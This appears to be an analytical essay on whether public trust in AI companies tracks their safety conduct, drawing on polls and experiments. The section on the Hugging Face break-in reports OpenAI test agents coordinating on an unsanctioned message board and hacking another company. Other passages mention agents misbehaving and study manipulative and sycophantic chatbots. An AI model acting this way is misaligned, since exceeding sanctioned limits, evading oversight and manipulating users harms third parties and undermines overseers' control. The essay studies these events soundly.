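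People also answered all the questions in one sitting, and a general liking for AI could push every answer in the same direction. If this liking had a correlation of 0.8 with both trust and satisfaction with safeguards, then trust and satisfaction would have a correlation of 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) even if neither affected the other. The correlation in the survey is 0.67. Trust could also cause satisfaction, if people who already trust AI assume that the safeguards must be adequate.

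Many respondents can't have been judging actual laws when they rated AI regulation. On average, 43% agreed that regulation and safeguards were adequate, but 83% didn't know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. So at least roughly a quarter of respondents thought the rules were adequate without knowing of any. People in countries covered by the European Union's AI Act were no more satisfied with regulation than people in other advanced economies, although the Act's first obligations took effect only after the survey.

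Another problem is that the model pools data from 47 countries, so some of its apparent ability to predict an individual's trust may reflect differences between countries. Countries such as India, Nigeria and China score high on nearly every measure, and across all 47, average trust and average satisfaction with safeguards correlate at 0.91. The researchers warn against inferring causes from these results.

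The model is even less informative about AI companies. It uses confidence in technology companies as an input, so it can't explain where that confidence comes from, and it includes no measure of what any company did. A company's conduct could affect trust by changing people's confidence or their sense of risk, but the model would capture only the resulting attitude.

### Trust in institutions that have little to do with AI

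Studies that measure trust in ordinary institutions avoid some of the overlap. *Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) surveyed 3,235 people in Britain and Japan. In both countries, people who trusted their government, university scientists and other people in general also tended to trust AI, even after controlling for demographics and attitudes to AI. The researchers think trust works partly as a shortcut, with people who can't assess a technology falling back on their opinion of those who build or regulate it.

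This kind of trust is probably slow to change. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times for *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*. Lasting differences between people in political trust, especially trust in the EU, strongly predicted how positive they were about AI. *Stability and change in political trust*, which draws on six long-running surveys from five countries, found that a person's political trust is stable in the long term, though it can change temporarily when politics changes. If trust in AI companies depends on political trust too, much of its basis is older than most of these companies, and a change in how one of them tests its models won't easily shift it.

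### Income and age in the United States

Institutional trust can't fully explain who trusts AI companies, because trust in them also differs between groups within one country. The table shows average net trust in ten AI brands among different groups of Americans, from Morning Consult data for March and April 2026.

| Group | Average net trust |
|---|---|
| Income under $50,000 | 7.8 |
| Income $50,000 to $99,900 | 12.4 |
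| Income $100,000 or more | 23.7 |
| Generation Z (the youngest adults) | 4.1 |
| Millennials | 17.7 |
| Generation X | 13.6 |
| Baby boomers | 9.3 |
| Men | 15.6 |
| Women | 8.7 |

The income gap here is 16 points, half the gap for "AI companies" as a group, partly because most people have no opinion of the average brand.

Across the 47 countries in the Melbourne and KPMG study, people with high incomes were about twice as likely to trust AI as people with low incomes. Both groups were similarly concerned about its risks, so the difference in trust doesn't seem to come from richer people thinking AI is safer. High earners were more likely to expect benefits from AI (90%, compared with 74% of low earners), and the gap was wider on regulation, which 69% of high earners and 28% of low earners considered adequate.

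People's trust in AI companies can depend on what they expect AI to do for them, and low earners may be right to expect less. Richard Edelman (2025), who runs the public relations firm Edelman, reports in *Trust is the missing ingredient in the AI boom* that 65% of Americans in the bottom quarter by income think generative AI will leave them behind, as do nearly half of high earners. A warehouse worker who expects to lose a job to AI and a lawyer who expects to save ten hours a week can agree about how well OpenAI tests its models and still disagree about whether to trust it.

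In most countries the oldest adults trust ChatGPT least, but in the United States the youngest are almost as sceptical, and Generation Z trusts AI brands less than any other generation does. Yet young Americans use AI the most, so using AI a lot doesn't guarantee trust in the companies that make it. In a November 2025 poll in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 73% of adults under 30 used AI for personal activities, compared with 50% of those aged 60 or over. Laughlin notes that Generation Z is less trusting of consumer brands generally, which may explain some of its scepticism. Worries about entry-level jobs may also contribute.

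### Whether using AI makes people trust it

People who use AI more tend to trust it more. The correlation in the Melbourne and KPMG study is 0.48, but this could be because use builds trust or because trusting people start using AI sooner.

National trends help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Suppose that 50% of users and 10% of non-users trust AI, and that use causes the whole difference. If the share of users rose from 31% to 49%, as it did for chatbots in the United States between 2024 and 2026, overall trust should rise from about 22% to 30%. Trust hasn't risen like that. Conjointly's *Americans are using AI, but they still don’t trust it* found a persistent gap between people who had used ChatGPT and people who hadn't, but the share who considered AI software trustworthy stayed between 26% and 35% and has shown no upward trend since the end of 2023. According to The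 Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, the share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in about a year, while trust in the information it gives stayed flat. Perhaps trusting people adopted AI early and doubters followed later, or bad news about AI cancelled out a real effect of use.

Following the same people over time is a better test. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students reported on their trust in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, after first trying it and again after a longer project. Increases in trust were more common after first use, and decreases were more common after extended use. Among students whose trust had risen at first, 49% said the project raised it further and 40% said the project lowered it. Their early trust seems to have come from a good first impression.

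Experience can also affect different kinds of trust in opposite ways. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they came to see AI as more reliable, but their ratings of its safety fell from 5.5 in the second wave to 4.9 in the third, close to the middle of the scale. This makes sense, because users can check whether an answer is right but can't see what happens to their data.

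Some evidence suggests that trust also leads to use. *From "usefulness" to "dependence"* found that people who trusted generative AI more at the start were more likely to intend to keep using it about 18 months later, though early trust explained only about 15% of the variation in that intention. Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, surveyed American employees three times and found a feedback loop. Expecting to gain from AI led people to believe in its competence, which led to emotional trust, which in turn strengthened their belief in its competence. Trust could therefore grow from a good first impression without any new information about safety.

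An experiment can rule out the possibility that trusting people choose to use AI more. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people spent five days having friendly conversations with a chatbot and also spent a period journaling. They thought AI was more empathetic after the conversations, but their trust in chatbots was practically the same (3.30 against 3.25). Five days is short, and a study this small could miss a small effect.

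From this evidence, I think use and trust probably reinforce each other a little, and disappointing experiences limit this effect. I would interpret the evidence the same way for any product. But these studies all measure trust in a tool rather than in the company that makes it.

Knowing more about AI also has mixed effects. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a survey of 934 people, self-rated AI literacy predicted trust much more strongly than frequency of use did (0.69 against 0.31). But in Bouyzourn and Birch's *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), university students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less. Feeling able to use AI well is largely a form of confidence in it, whereas understanding how it works may make people more aware of its errors. Neither study measured what people knew about companies' safety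 conduct.

### The partisan gap

Opinion of OpenAI has split along party lines. Axios reports that the company's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. For Anthropic, the 2026 gap was 1 point. Morning Consult found a similar split for AI brands in general. Democrats' average net trust fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18.

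Republicans and Democrats were judging the same OpenAI, so if both groups had responded only to its safety conduct and had cared about the same things, their scores should have moved together. Differences in chatbot use don't explain the split either. *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12,224 Americans twice, a year apart, found that Democratic-leaning people were more likely to use chatbots. Since users tend to be more trusting, this should have made Democrats more favourable than Republicans.

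Political cues are the obvious alternative explanation. The White House changed hands between the two surveys, and President Trump embraced the AI industry. Axios also found widening partisan gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Nvidia mainly makes chips and TikTok is a video app, so their safety conduct has little in common with OpenAI's. A shared political cause seems more likely than people separately reassessing the safety conduct of all five companies.

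But Democrats and Republicans could be judging different parts of the same conduct. A Democrat might trust OpenAI less because of its energy use or its closeness to the administration, while a Republican might trust it more for keeping America ahead of China. Both would be responding to things the company does, even if few of them concern safety.

Anthropic is the best case for this reply. It angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards that stop the military from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That decision about safeguards may have won over Democrats and put off Republicans. If Anthropic would otherwise have had the same 12-point partisan gap as OpenAI, the dispute removed about 11 points of it. But the administration's anger was itself a political cue. A Democrat could have warmed to Anthropic because it refused to help with surveillance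 or because Trump was attacking it, and the score would be the same either way.

Anthropic's 1-point gap is also imprecise. Each company received only about 325 ratings, so perhaps 110 came from each party. If individual scores typically vary by 20 points, chance alone could move the gap by about 5 points in either direction. OpenAI's 12-point gap is too large to attribute to chance alone. Anthropic has no earlier score, so nobody can tell whether its gap has changed.

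I would put most of OpenAI's widening gap down to political cues, mainly because the same thing happened to such different companies.

### What people worry about and what experts grade

Regardless of party, people may care about different conduct than the experts do. In its May survey, Morning Consult asked Americans which criticisms of US AI companies they agreed with. The table compares some of their answers with the six domains of the AI Safety Index.

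| Criticism | Agree (%) | Place in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Their products spread misinformation or fake content | 39 | No domain of its own |
| Their products threaten jobs | 38 | None |
| They collect and misuse personal data | 33 | Part of current harms |
| People form unhealthy relationships with their products | 31 | Part of current harms |
| They waste electricity and water | 29 | None |
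| Their products could end human civilisation | 20 | Existential safety, and much of risk assessment and safety frameworks |

The criticism that the fewest people accept is central to about half of the index's grade, while privacy is one topic within a domain worth a sixth of it. If reviewers gave privacy a quarter of that domain's weight, a company that went from an F to an A on privacy would gain only 0.17 points overall, about half the distance between a C and a C+. Its customers might reasonably trust it much more, but they would look badly informed if their trust were compared with the index.

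The index's priorities may still be right. A small chance of catastrophe can matter more than a common nuisance, and experts are supposed to notice dangers that other people miss. The public has some concern about those dangers too, since AI safety came within a point of privacy among pause supporters in Just Capital's survey. But because of the mismatch, a weak correlation between trust and the index could mean either that people ignore conduct or that they respond to conduct the index barely counts.

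An older survey suggests that people do sometimes respond to a company's conduct. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, a review of research on trust in AI, describes a 2018 survey in which Americans rated how far they trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public interest. Facebook came last, below other technology companies. News had recently broken that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. There is no earlier survey for comparison, so Facebook's low rating can't be attributed entirely to the scandal, but the scandal is a plausible reason for people to have singled out one company. If so, they were judging Facebook on how it handled personal data, which is a reasonable clue to whether it would handle AI responsibly.

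This explanation works less well for jobs. Any successful AI company may put people out of work, however well it tests its models. Anger about job losses is therefore likely to lower trust in the whole industry without helping people tell careful companies from careless ones.

The public and the experts also prioritize different safeguards. Gillespie and colleagues asked respondents whether each of eight measures would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The right to keep their own data out of the system was the most popular, at 86%. Independent third-party checks came last, at 74%, although they are among the main things the index's reviewers look for when grading a company's risk assessment.

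## Trust before and after safety incidents

If people judge AI companies partly by their safety conduct, trust in a company should fall when a serious failure becomes public. Several failures became public in 2026, and Americans' general opinion of AI barely changed around them. But most polls taken near those events measured opinion of AI in general or the whole industry, so they could have missed a large loss of trust in one company.

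### Linking a change in trust to an event

Pollsters can measure how an event changed trust only if they ask the same question before and after it. In a May 2026 survey that Laughlin reports, 12% of Americans agreed that the leaders of US AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy. Four months later, in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 24% said they had "a lot" of or "some" trust in those leaders. The difference probably comes from the wording, because people find it easier to choose "some" from four answers than to agree with a flattering statement. Trust probably didn't double over a summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company.

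Pew asked about confidence in AI companies from 17 to 23 February 2026, and its survey ended the day before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. Someone who knew only the month might mistake Pew's result for the public's response to that decision.

With a comparison company that had nothing to do with the event, the estimate is

effect = change in trust in the company involved − change in trust in the comparison company.

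Suppose OpenAI's net trust fell from 9 to 3 after an incident, while Google's fell from 23 to 21. The estimated effect would be −6 − (−2), or −4 points. The subtraction removes anything that hurt both companies equally, such as anger about layoffs, but it also removes any harm the incident did to trust in Google. If the incident itself had caused Google's 2-point drop, OpenAI's true loss would be 6 points.

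Few polls are large enough to detect an effect of 4 points. For companies about as well known as OpenAI, sampling error could move the estimated effect by about 9 points in either direction if 1,000 people rated each company before the incident and another 1,000 rated each one after it. With 5,000 people each time, the error could still be about 4 points in either direction.

An incident can change trust only among people who hear about it. If 30% of adults heard about one, and net trust among them fell by 10 points, the national figure would fall by 3 points. So an unchanged poll result could mean that people heard about a failure and didn't mind, or that most of them never heard about it.

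### Opinion since 2021

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The table shows the results (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Survey | More concerned (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
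| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the change came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The arrival of the technology is a more likely cause than any company's failure. Since then the share has stayed between 50% and 52%, and differences that small could be sampling error.

The total held steady, but views in two age groups moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%.

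Confidence in the companies looks equally steady. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in them, the same share as in August 2024. Meanwhile, the share who use ChatGPT rose from 23% to 44%, though Pew changed the question slightly.

Morning Consult's average net trust for ten AI brands moved more, rising from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 in October, then falling to 8.5 in April 2026. The fall reversed a bit more than half of the earlier rise. Chatbot use kept growing throughout. A scandal at one company can't explain the fall, because each brand is only a tenth of the average, and one brand would have had to lose 36 points to lower it by 3.6.

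Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar rise and partial fall. The share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, still a little above its level in 2023 and 2024. Pew's yearly question could easily miss a change that began and partly reversed between two surveys, and it measures feelings towards AI rather than trust in anyone.

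The leading companies' safety scores followed a different pattern from all of these movements. They rose slightly between July 2025 and July 2026, while average trust rose and then fell.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around January 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images, including some of minors. Reports of this contributed to xAI's F for current harms in the AI Safety Index.

Net trust in xAI also fell, by 5.5 points between April 2025 and April 2026, the largest loss among the ten brands that Laughlin compares. Because few people have an opinion of xAI, its score varies less by chance than OpenAI's, and the fall is too large to be sampling error even if only 700 people a month answered the question. But most of those twelve months came before the images.

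The result also depends greatly on which company xAI is compared with. The AI search company Perplexity lost 5.4 points over the same year and Meta AI lost 5, so xAI had almost no extra loss relative to either. Its extra loss was 11.5 points relative to Gemini, which gained 6, but Gemini is a poor comparison because trust in it had already been rising steadily. The average of the other nine brands is a more defensible comparison and gives xAI an extra loss of about 4.5 points. That figure still includes the effects of everything else that happened to xAI during the year, such as changes in people's opinion of Elon Musk. It also misses some people disgusted by the images, because Morning Consult asks about xAI and not the better-known Grok.

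Two American polls from closer to the event found different levels of distrust in AI, but they may not be comparable. In December 2025, YouGov found that 41% of adults distrusted AI. In a poll for *The Economist* on 13–16 February, YouGov (2026) found that 58% trusted it little or not at all. In the February poll, 93% of people either trusted or distrusted AI, so few gave a neutral answer. The December survey may well have offered a neutral option, which would explain much of the 17-point difference. Neither question mentioned xAI.

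Polls outside the United States don't settle the matter. YouGov found in December 2025 that 18% of Britons trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, which provides a baseline for AI in general but not for xAI. Minderoo surveyed 2,010 Australian adults on 20–28 January for its *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026). Digital privacy ranked first among ten issues, with 87% calling it important to them personally. Australians might have been almost as concerned in December, so this single result can't show what effect the images had.

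There is no clear sign that the images damaged trust in other AI companies. In Pew's February survey, about a month later, confidence in the industry was as low as in 2024. Average trust in AI brands did fall between October and April, but trust in Gemini rose over the full year.

The same Pew survey found that 8% of adults used Grok. In earlier years Pew had asked only about ChatGPT, so its figures can't show whether Grok had lost users. Someone who had tried Grok once and stopped might also have answered yes, because Pew asked whether people "ever" used each chatbot.

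### Anthropic's refusal to lift military limits

In early 2026, Anthropic refused under heavy pressure to lift its limits on military surveillance and autonomous weapons. If people follow safety conduct and approve of such limits, their trust in Anthropic should have risen. But Anthropic also abandoned its pause promise in the same weeks, which should have lowered trust among those who noticed.

Anthropic's net trust rose by 1.4 points between April 2025 and April 2026, while OpenAI's fell by 2.2. Anthropic was one of only three brands out of ten to gain. But even with 5,000 respondents a month, sampling error could move Anthropic's change by about 2 points in either direction. The 3.6-point gap between the two companies' changes is about the largest that chance would normally produce with samples that size, and chance would produce it more often with smaller ones. The dispute may have raised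 trust in Anthropic slightly, but these figures are too imprecise to show whether it did.

Anthropic placed high in the Axios Harris reputation ranking, which is based on ratings from the weeks of the dispute. The company has no earlier score, so the ranking can't show whether its reputation improved.

In April, Alvarez and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's "tussle" with the Department of Defense had made big headlines. But fewer than half of the registered voters in their March survey had heard of Anthropic, so the dispute can hardly have raised most Americans' opinion of the company.

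The public wasn't predisposed to take Anthropic's side. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), conducted between 18 February and 1 March, 58% of Americans surveyed trusted the military a great deal or somewhat to use technology responsibly, compared with 47% for technology companies. That makes Anthropic's good reputation in the same weeks more notable, although the people who rated it were unusually well informed.

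It is similarly hard to tell whether many people switched to Claude. In August, YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) reported which tools recent users of generative AI most preferred. ChatGPT led with 33.7%, followed by Gemini with 18.2%, and Claude came fifth with 6.1%. Gemini had gained the most during 2026, though its maker's military work was not central to the dispute. If the dispute won Claude new users, they were too few to make it a common first choice.

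### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

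The attack was public by 22 July, when Rowe (2026) reported in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* that OpenAI expected such attacks to become more common as models got better at hacking. In September, researchers said that warning signs had appeared two months before the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). The later news arguably revealed more about OpenAI's conduct, because it concerned whether staff had noticed the signs and acted on them, but a poll taken in August could not have captured the public's reaction to it.

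Quinnipiac provides the best pair of before-and-after polls. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% thought the opposite. Quinnipiac describes this as "little changed" from its poll published on 30 March. If each poll covered about 1,000 people, a change of up to 4 points in the first figure could have been chance, so a small effect is still possible. A large effect on general attitudes seems unlikely, unless good news about AI cancelled it out.

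This question is a weak test of trust in OpenAI, however, because someone could be appalled by the company's security and still expect ChatGPT to help with their homework. The break-in also doesn't seem to have turned autonomous AI into people's main fear. In the September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing it on their own.

Several other polls fall close to the event:

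- Pew's survey of 22–28 June, with 52% more concerned than excited, is a recent baseline. Pew could repeat the question, although its waves have been about a year apart.
- Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey that ran from 5 July to 1 August. Its researchers could compare people who answered before 22 July with people who answered later. They would have to check that the two groups were otherwise similar, because people who respond quickly to online surveys may differ from those who need reminders.
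- In August, YouGov asked Britons who bore most responsibility when AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during testing. 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government and 7% the organisation that was hacked.

The British answers show that most people attribute this kind of failure to the company's conduct, and few to bad luck or the victim's weak security. That rules out one reason trust might not fall, but people who blame a company when asked may not remember its name months later or trust it less.

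The August poll of young Americans by CNBC and Generation Lab gives no sign that the break-in reduced trust in OpenAI's Sam Altman in particular. Wilkins reports about as much distrust of Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies had nothing to do with it. But a single poll can't rule out that Altman was much more trusted than the other two in June and lost that lead, or that the break-in reduced trust in all three.

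Morning Consult could measure the effect on OpenAI much better, because it asks about the company every day and also asks about competitors. The figures Laughlin reports stop in April. Monthly scores for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from May to October would show whether OpenAI lost trust, whether its competitors did too, and whether the loss lasted.

Evidence about use is limited for the same reason. YouGov published its August ranking, which ChatGPT led by a wide margin, only two weeks after the news broke. People would have had little time to switch, and most of the answers may predate the break-in. Leaving ChatGPT would also have done little to protect anyone, because the agents attacked another company during an internal test and did not target customers' conversations.

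### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The last poll before the lawsuit was YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), which asked Americans about the leaders of major AI companies on 13 November, three days earlier. The timing is almost ideal for a baseline, but the question covers the leaders as a group, so repeating it would show whether the lawsuit affected trust in the industry, not in OpenAI in particular. All the polls discussed here came before 16 November, so they can't show whether the lawsuit changed trust in OpenAI or its rivals, or what people use.

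A fall in trust after the lawsuit would also be harder to interpret than a fall in July, because OpenAI's safeguards didn't get worse when the state sued. If trust stayed the same after the break-in and then fell after the lawsuit, people would be responding to publicity, or to the judgment of an official they considered credible. That could still be a reasonable way to learn about conduct, especially if the case reveals new documents. But California is heavily Democratic, and its involvement could make the break-in a partisan issue. If trust fell among Democrats but held steady or rose among Republicans, that would suggest that politics mattered more than the evidence.

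### Opinion in autumn 2026

The most recent polls show little public trust in the AI industry. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% said "not so much", and only 3% said they had a lot.

An Associated Press and NORC poll, also from September, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

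Pew had asked a similar question in February, when 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the later poll gave a definite answer. Among people with a view, the share answering "too fast" fell from 75% to 65%. The change in the available answers explains these figures better than the break-in having no effect, or people becoming more relaxed about AI after its most widely reported security failure.

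*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2 October 2026) reported that three in five people in Britain had a negative view of AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular. This suggests that Britons see AI companies as a problem, but not in the way they see companies whose main products are harmful when used as intended.

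On 25 September, two months after the break-in, YouGov also asked Britons a question unusually relevant to it. *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) concerned companies' ability to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. Because YouGov asked the question only once, the answers can only provide a baseline. To find out how the next incident affects trust, pollsters would need to ask this kind of question regularly and about named companies.

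The American surveys from September came before the October disclosures that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had misbehaved, while YouGov's November question came after them.

### Layoffs, data centres and politics

Trust in AI brands fell between October 2025 and April 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. People had other worries about AI in those months, and worry about jobs is the best-supported explanation for the fall.

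CBS News (2026) polled Americans on 13–15 May and found that 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers and 68% thought they were trying to make people's tasks easier, so many people believed both. Gallup found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Among adults under 30, that share rose from 62% to 75%, while the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%.

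Pew's data show whether this pattern holds across age groups. The table gives changes between August 2024 and June 2026, in percentage points.

| Age | Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | More concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The more a group's fear of job losses grew, the more its concern about AI grew. Ranking the four age groups by either increase gives the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. With so few groups, this is suggestive rather than conclusive, and a general dislike of AI could raise both measures. But it fits the idea that young people came to view AI more negatively because they feared for their careers. None of the change in the table can be a reaction to the break-in, because Pew finished its survey almost a month before the news.

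People clearly worry about data centres and electricity prices, but there is less evidence that these lowered trust. In Morning Consult's May survey, the share of people expecting AI to have a bad effect on energy prices over the next five years exceeded the share expecting a good effect by 13 points. The gap was 8 points for job opportunities "for people like you". Wilkins reports that 60% of young adults wanted data centre construction to slow down, and Ortutay and Sanders describe data centres as a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. To show that electricity prices reduced trust, pollsters would need to find that trust fell more where bills had risen more.

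AI was already unpopular before the summer. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters found that 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively (Fortune, 2026). Only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse net ratings. The poll ran from 27 February to 3 March, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so any credit Anthropic earned for its stand did not make AI popular.

Politics probably explains only part of the fall in trust in AI brands. Democrats' average net trust fell by about 5 points between October and April, while Republicans' barely changed. If Democrats, Republicans and independents each make up about a third of adults, the Democrats' fall accounts for less than half of the overall 3.6-point drop. Independents' trust must then have fallen at least as much as Democrats', which a purely partisan reaction would not explain.

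Gallup's results fit a partisan explanation even less well. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% among Republicans, the largest decline of any political group, even though a Republican president was promoting the technology. Gallup's question covers all businesses that use AI, so Republicans may have been thinking of their employers or banks. Ortutay and Sanders report that by autumn, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

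Layoffs, data centres and politics explain changes in opinion of the whole industry better than they explain differences between companies. Google builds enormous data centres and its AI threatens office jobs as much as any other company's, yet trust in Gemini rose while trust in xAI fell. xAI's poor safety conduct, including its handling of Grok, may explain some of that difference, but satisfaction with Gemini and dislike of Musk may matter as much.

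## Experiments on whether safety information changes trust

Unlike polls taken around a safety incident, experiments can separate the effect of safety information from the effect of other news, because researchers choose at random who receives the information. They then ask everyone the same questions. With enough people, the groups should be alike on average in income, politics and existing opinions of AI, as well as in traits nobody thought to measure. If the informed group trusts a company less, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the information is almost certainly the reason.

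These experiments are unrealistic in ways that could exaggerate the effect of safety information on trust. Participants have to read the information, whereas most people would never come across a report on AI safety, so the effect on a whole country could be much smaller. Researchers also usually measure trust within minutes, before the company has replied or another story has replaced the first one, so even an effect that looks large in the experiment could be gone within a week.

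No published experiment seems to have shown people the safety grades of named AI companies and then measured their trust in those companies. The closest ones test the effects of warnings about a chatbot, descriptions of unnamed companies, and news of failures by invented or unfamiliar AI systems.

### Warnings about a chatbot

People trust a chatbot much less when they learn that it has been trying to manipulate them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants interacted with a manipulative AI, and an interface flagged its tactics to some of them. Those who saw the flags rated their trust in the AI's good intentions 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among those who didn't. The gap is 0.84 times the standard deviation of individual answers, which was about 1.8 (d = 0.84). If the answers follow a bell curve, about 80% of the people who didn't see the flags trusted the AI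 more than the average person who did.

Participants also at least partly distinguished between the AI's motives and its abilities. The flags lowered ratings of how ethical it was by 0.85 standard deviations, but ratings of how capable it was by only 0.52.

General warnings have a much weaker effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tells people what they want to hear. The 2,610 participants saw no label, a label disclosing that they were dealing with an AI, a warning that the AI was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the impact of sycophancy. The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two warnings lowered trust in the AI's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, which was below the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect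 of interest. The warnings also had little effect on how much the AI's advice influenced people.

The two studies used different AIs and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. But flags on specific tactics give people evidence about something that has just happened to them, while a label only describes a general tendency. Most safety information about AI companies, such as a letter grade or a summary of a company's testing policy, is like the label because it doesn't describe anything the reader has experienced.

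Warnings can also change how people judge particular answers without changing their overall trust. *Safety Nudges* (2026) studied a tool that warns people about risks while they use chatbots. Over two weeks, participants came to see chatbots' answers as less reliably correct, but there was no matching change in their overall trust in chatbots. The study compared the same people before and after, so the warnings may not be the only cause. In a written follow-up, 13 people described the tool as a reminder, a check, a source of reassurance or a safety net. Some users may therefore have felt that the warnings made chatbots safer to rely on, which would offset the doubts the warnings raised. A poll question about trusting a company "to do the right thing" could fail to detect this change in how people judge answers.

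### Descriptions of companies

All three of those studies measured trust in an AI system. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) asked about imaginary companies that make such systems. The researchers described each company by five characteristics, each with three possible levels, which gives 243 combinations. One characteristic was whether the company followed international standards, national standards or only its own. Each participant rated 40 descriptions, and the researchers discarded the first 13 as practice without telling participants.

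Transparency and benevolence raised trust most. Prissé and colleagues defined a benevolent company as one that considered its technology's benefits for society and took customers' feedback into account. Following outside standards also raised trust, while data quality and reliability mattered less. The researchers think participants assumed that the technology would work well enough for their own limited use. If people also assume that the technology is safe enough, good safety test results won't raise their trust much.

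These results offer some support for the idea that better conduct earns trust, but the design made that effect easier to find. The researchers told participants whether a company was transparent. In real life, people would usually hear this from the company itself, and a transparent company would also be telling them about its failures. None of the five characteristics was a record of incidents.

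Xu and Dong (2026), in *The responsibility to inform*, came closer to real conditions by showing 270 people in the United States and 275 in China communication from AI companies that was either high or low in transparency. In both countries, the transparent version made people more willing to use the company's product because it gave them the sense that the company was offering substantial information and holding itself accountable. A sense that the company was inviting participation didn't contribute, which fits poorly with the importance of customer feedback in the previous experiment.

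Readiness to use a chatbot isn't the same as trust, since people may feel ready because they know when to doubt it. A bigger problem for measuring whether trust tracks conduct is that the experiment varied only what companies said. Their conduct didn't vary, because the transparency existed only in the text. A careless company with a good communications department could produce the same text and presumably get the same benefit.

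An independent audit should be harder to fake. The best evidence on how people react to the details of audits comes from elections. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues ran survey experiments with 2,000 Americans and found that how an audit was conducted, including who did it, affected confidence much more than its findings did, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. This reaction is reasonable when an election's results are legitimate, because a proper audit will have little to report. Audits of AI companies could have very different findings. If people reacted to them in the same way, a company could earn trust by hiring a respected auditor, even if the resulting report was mediocre.

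### The missing experiment

An experiment on whether safety grades change trust would need real companies, real grades and a delay before the final measurement. Researchers could randomly assign adults to four groups:

- One reads customer satisfaction scores for six AI companies, which say nothing about safety.
- One reads the same companies' grades from the AI Safety Index.
- One reads only that xAI got an F.
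- One reads only that Anthropic got a C+.

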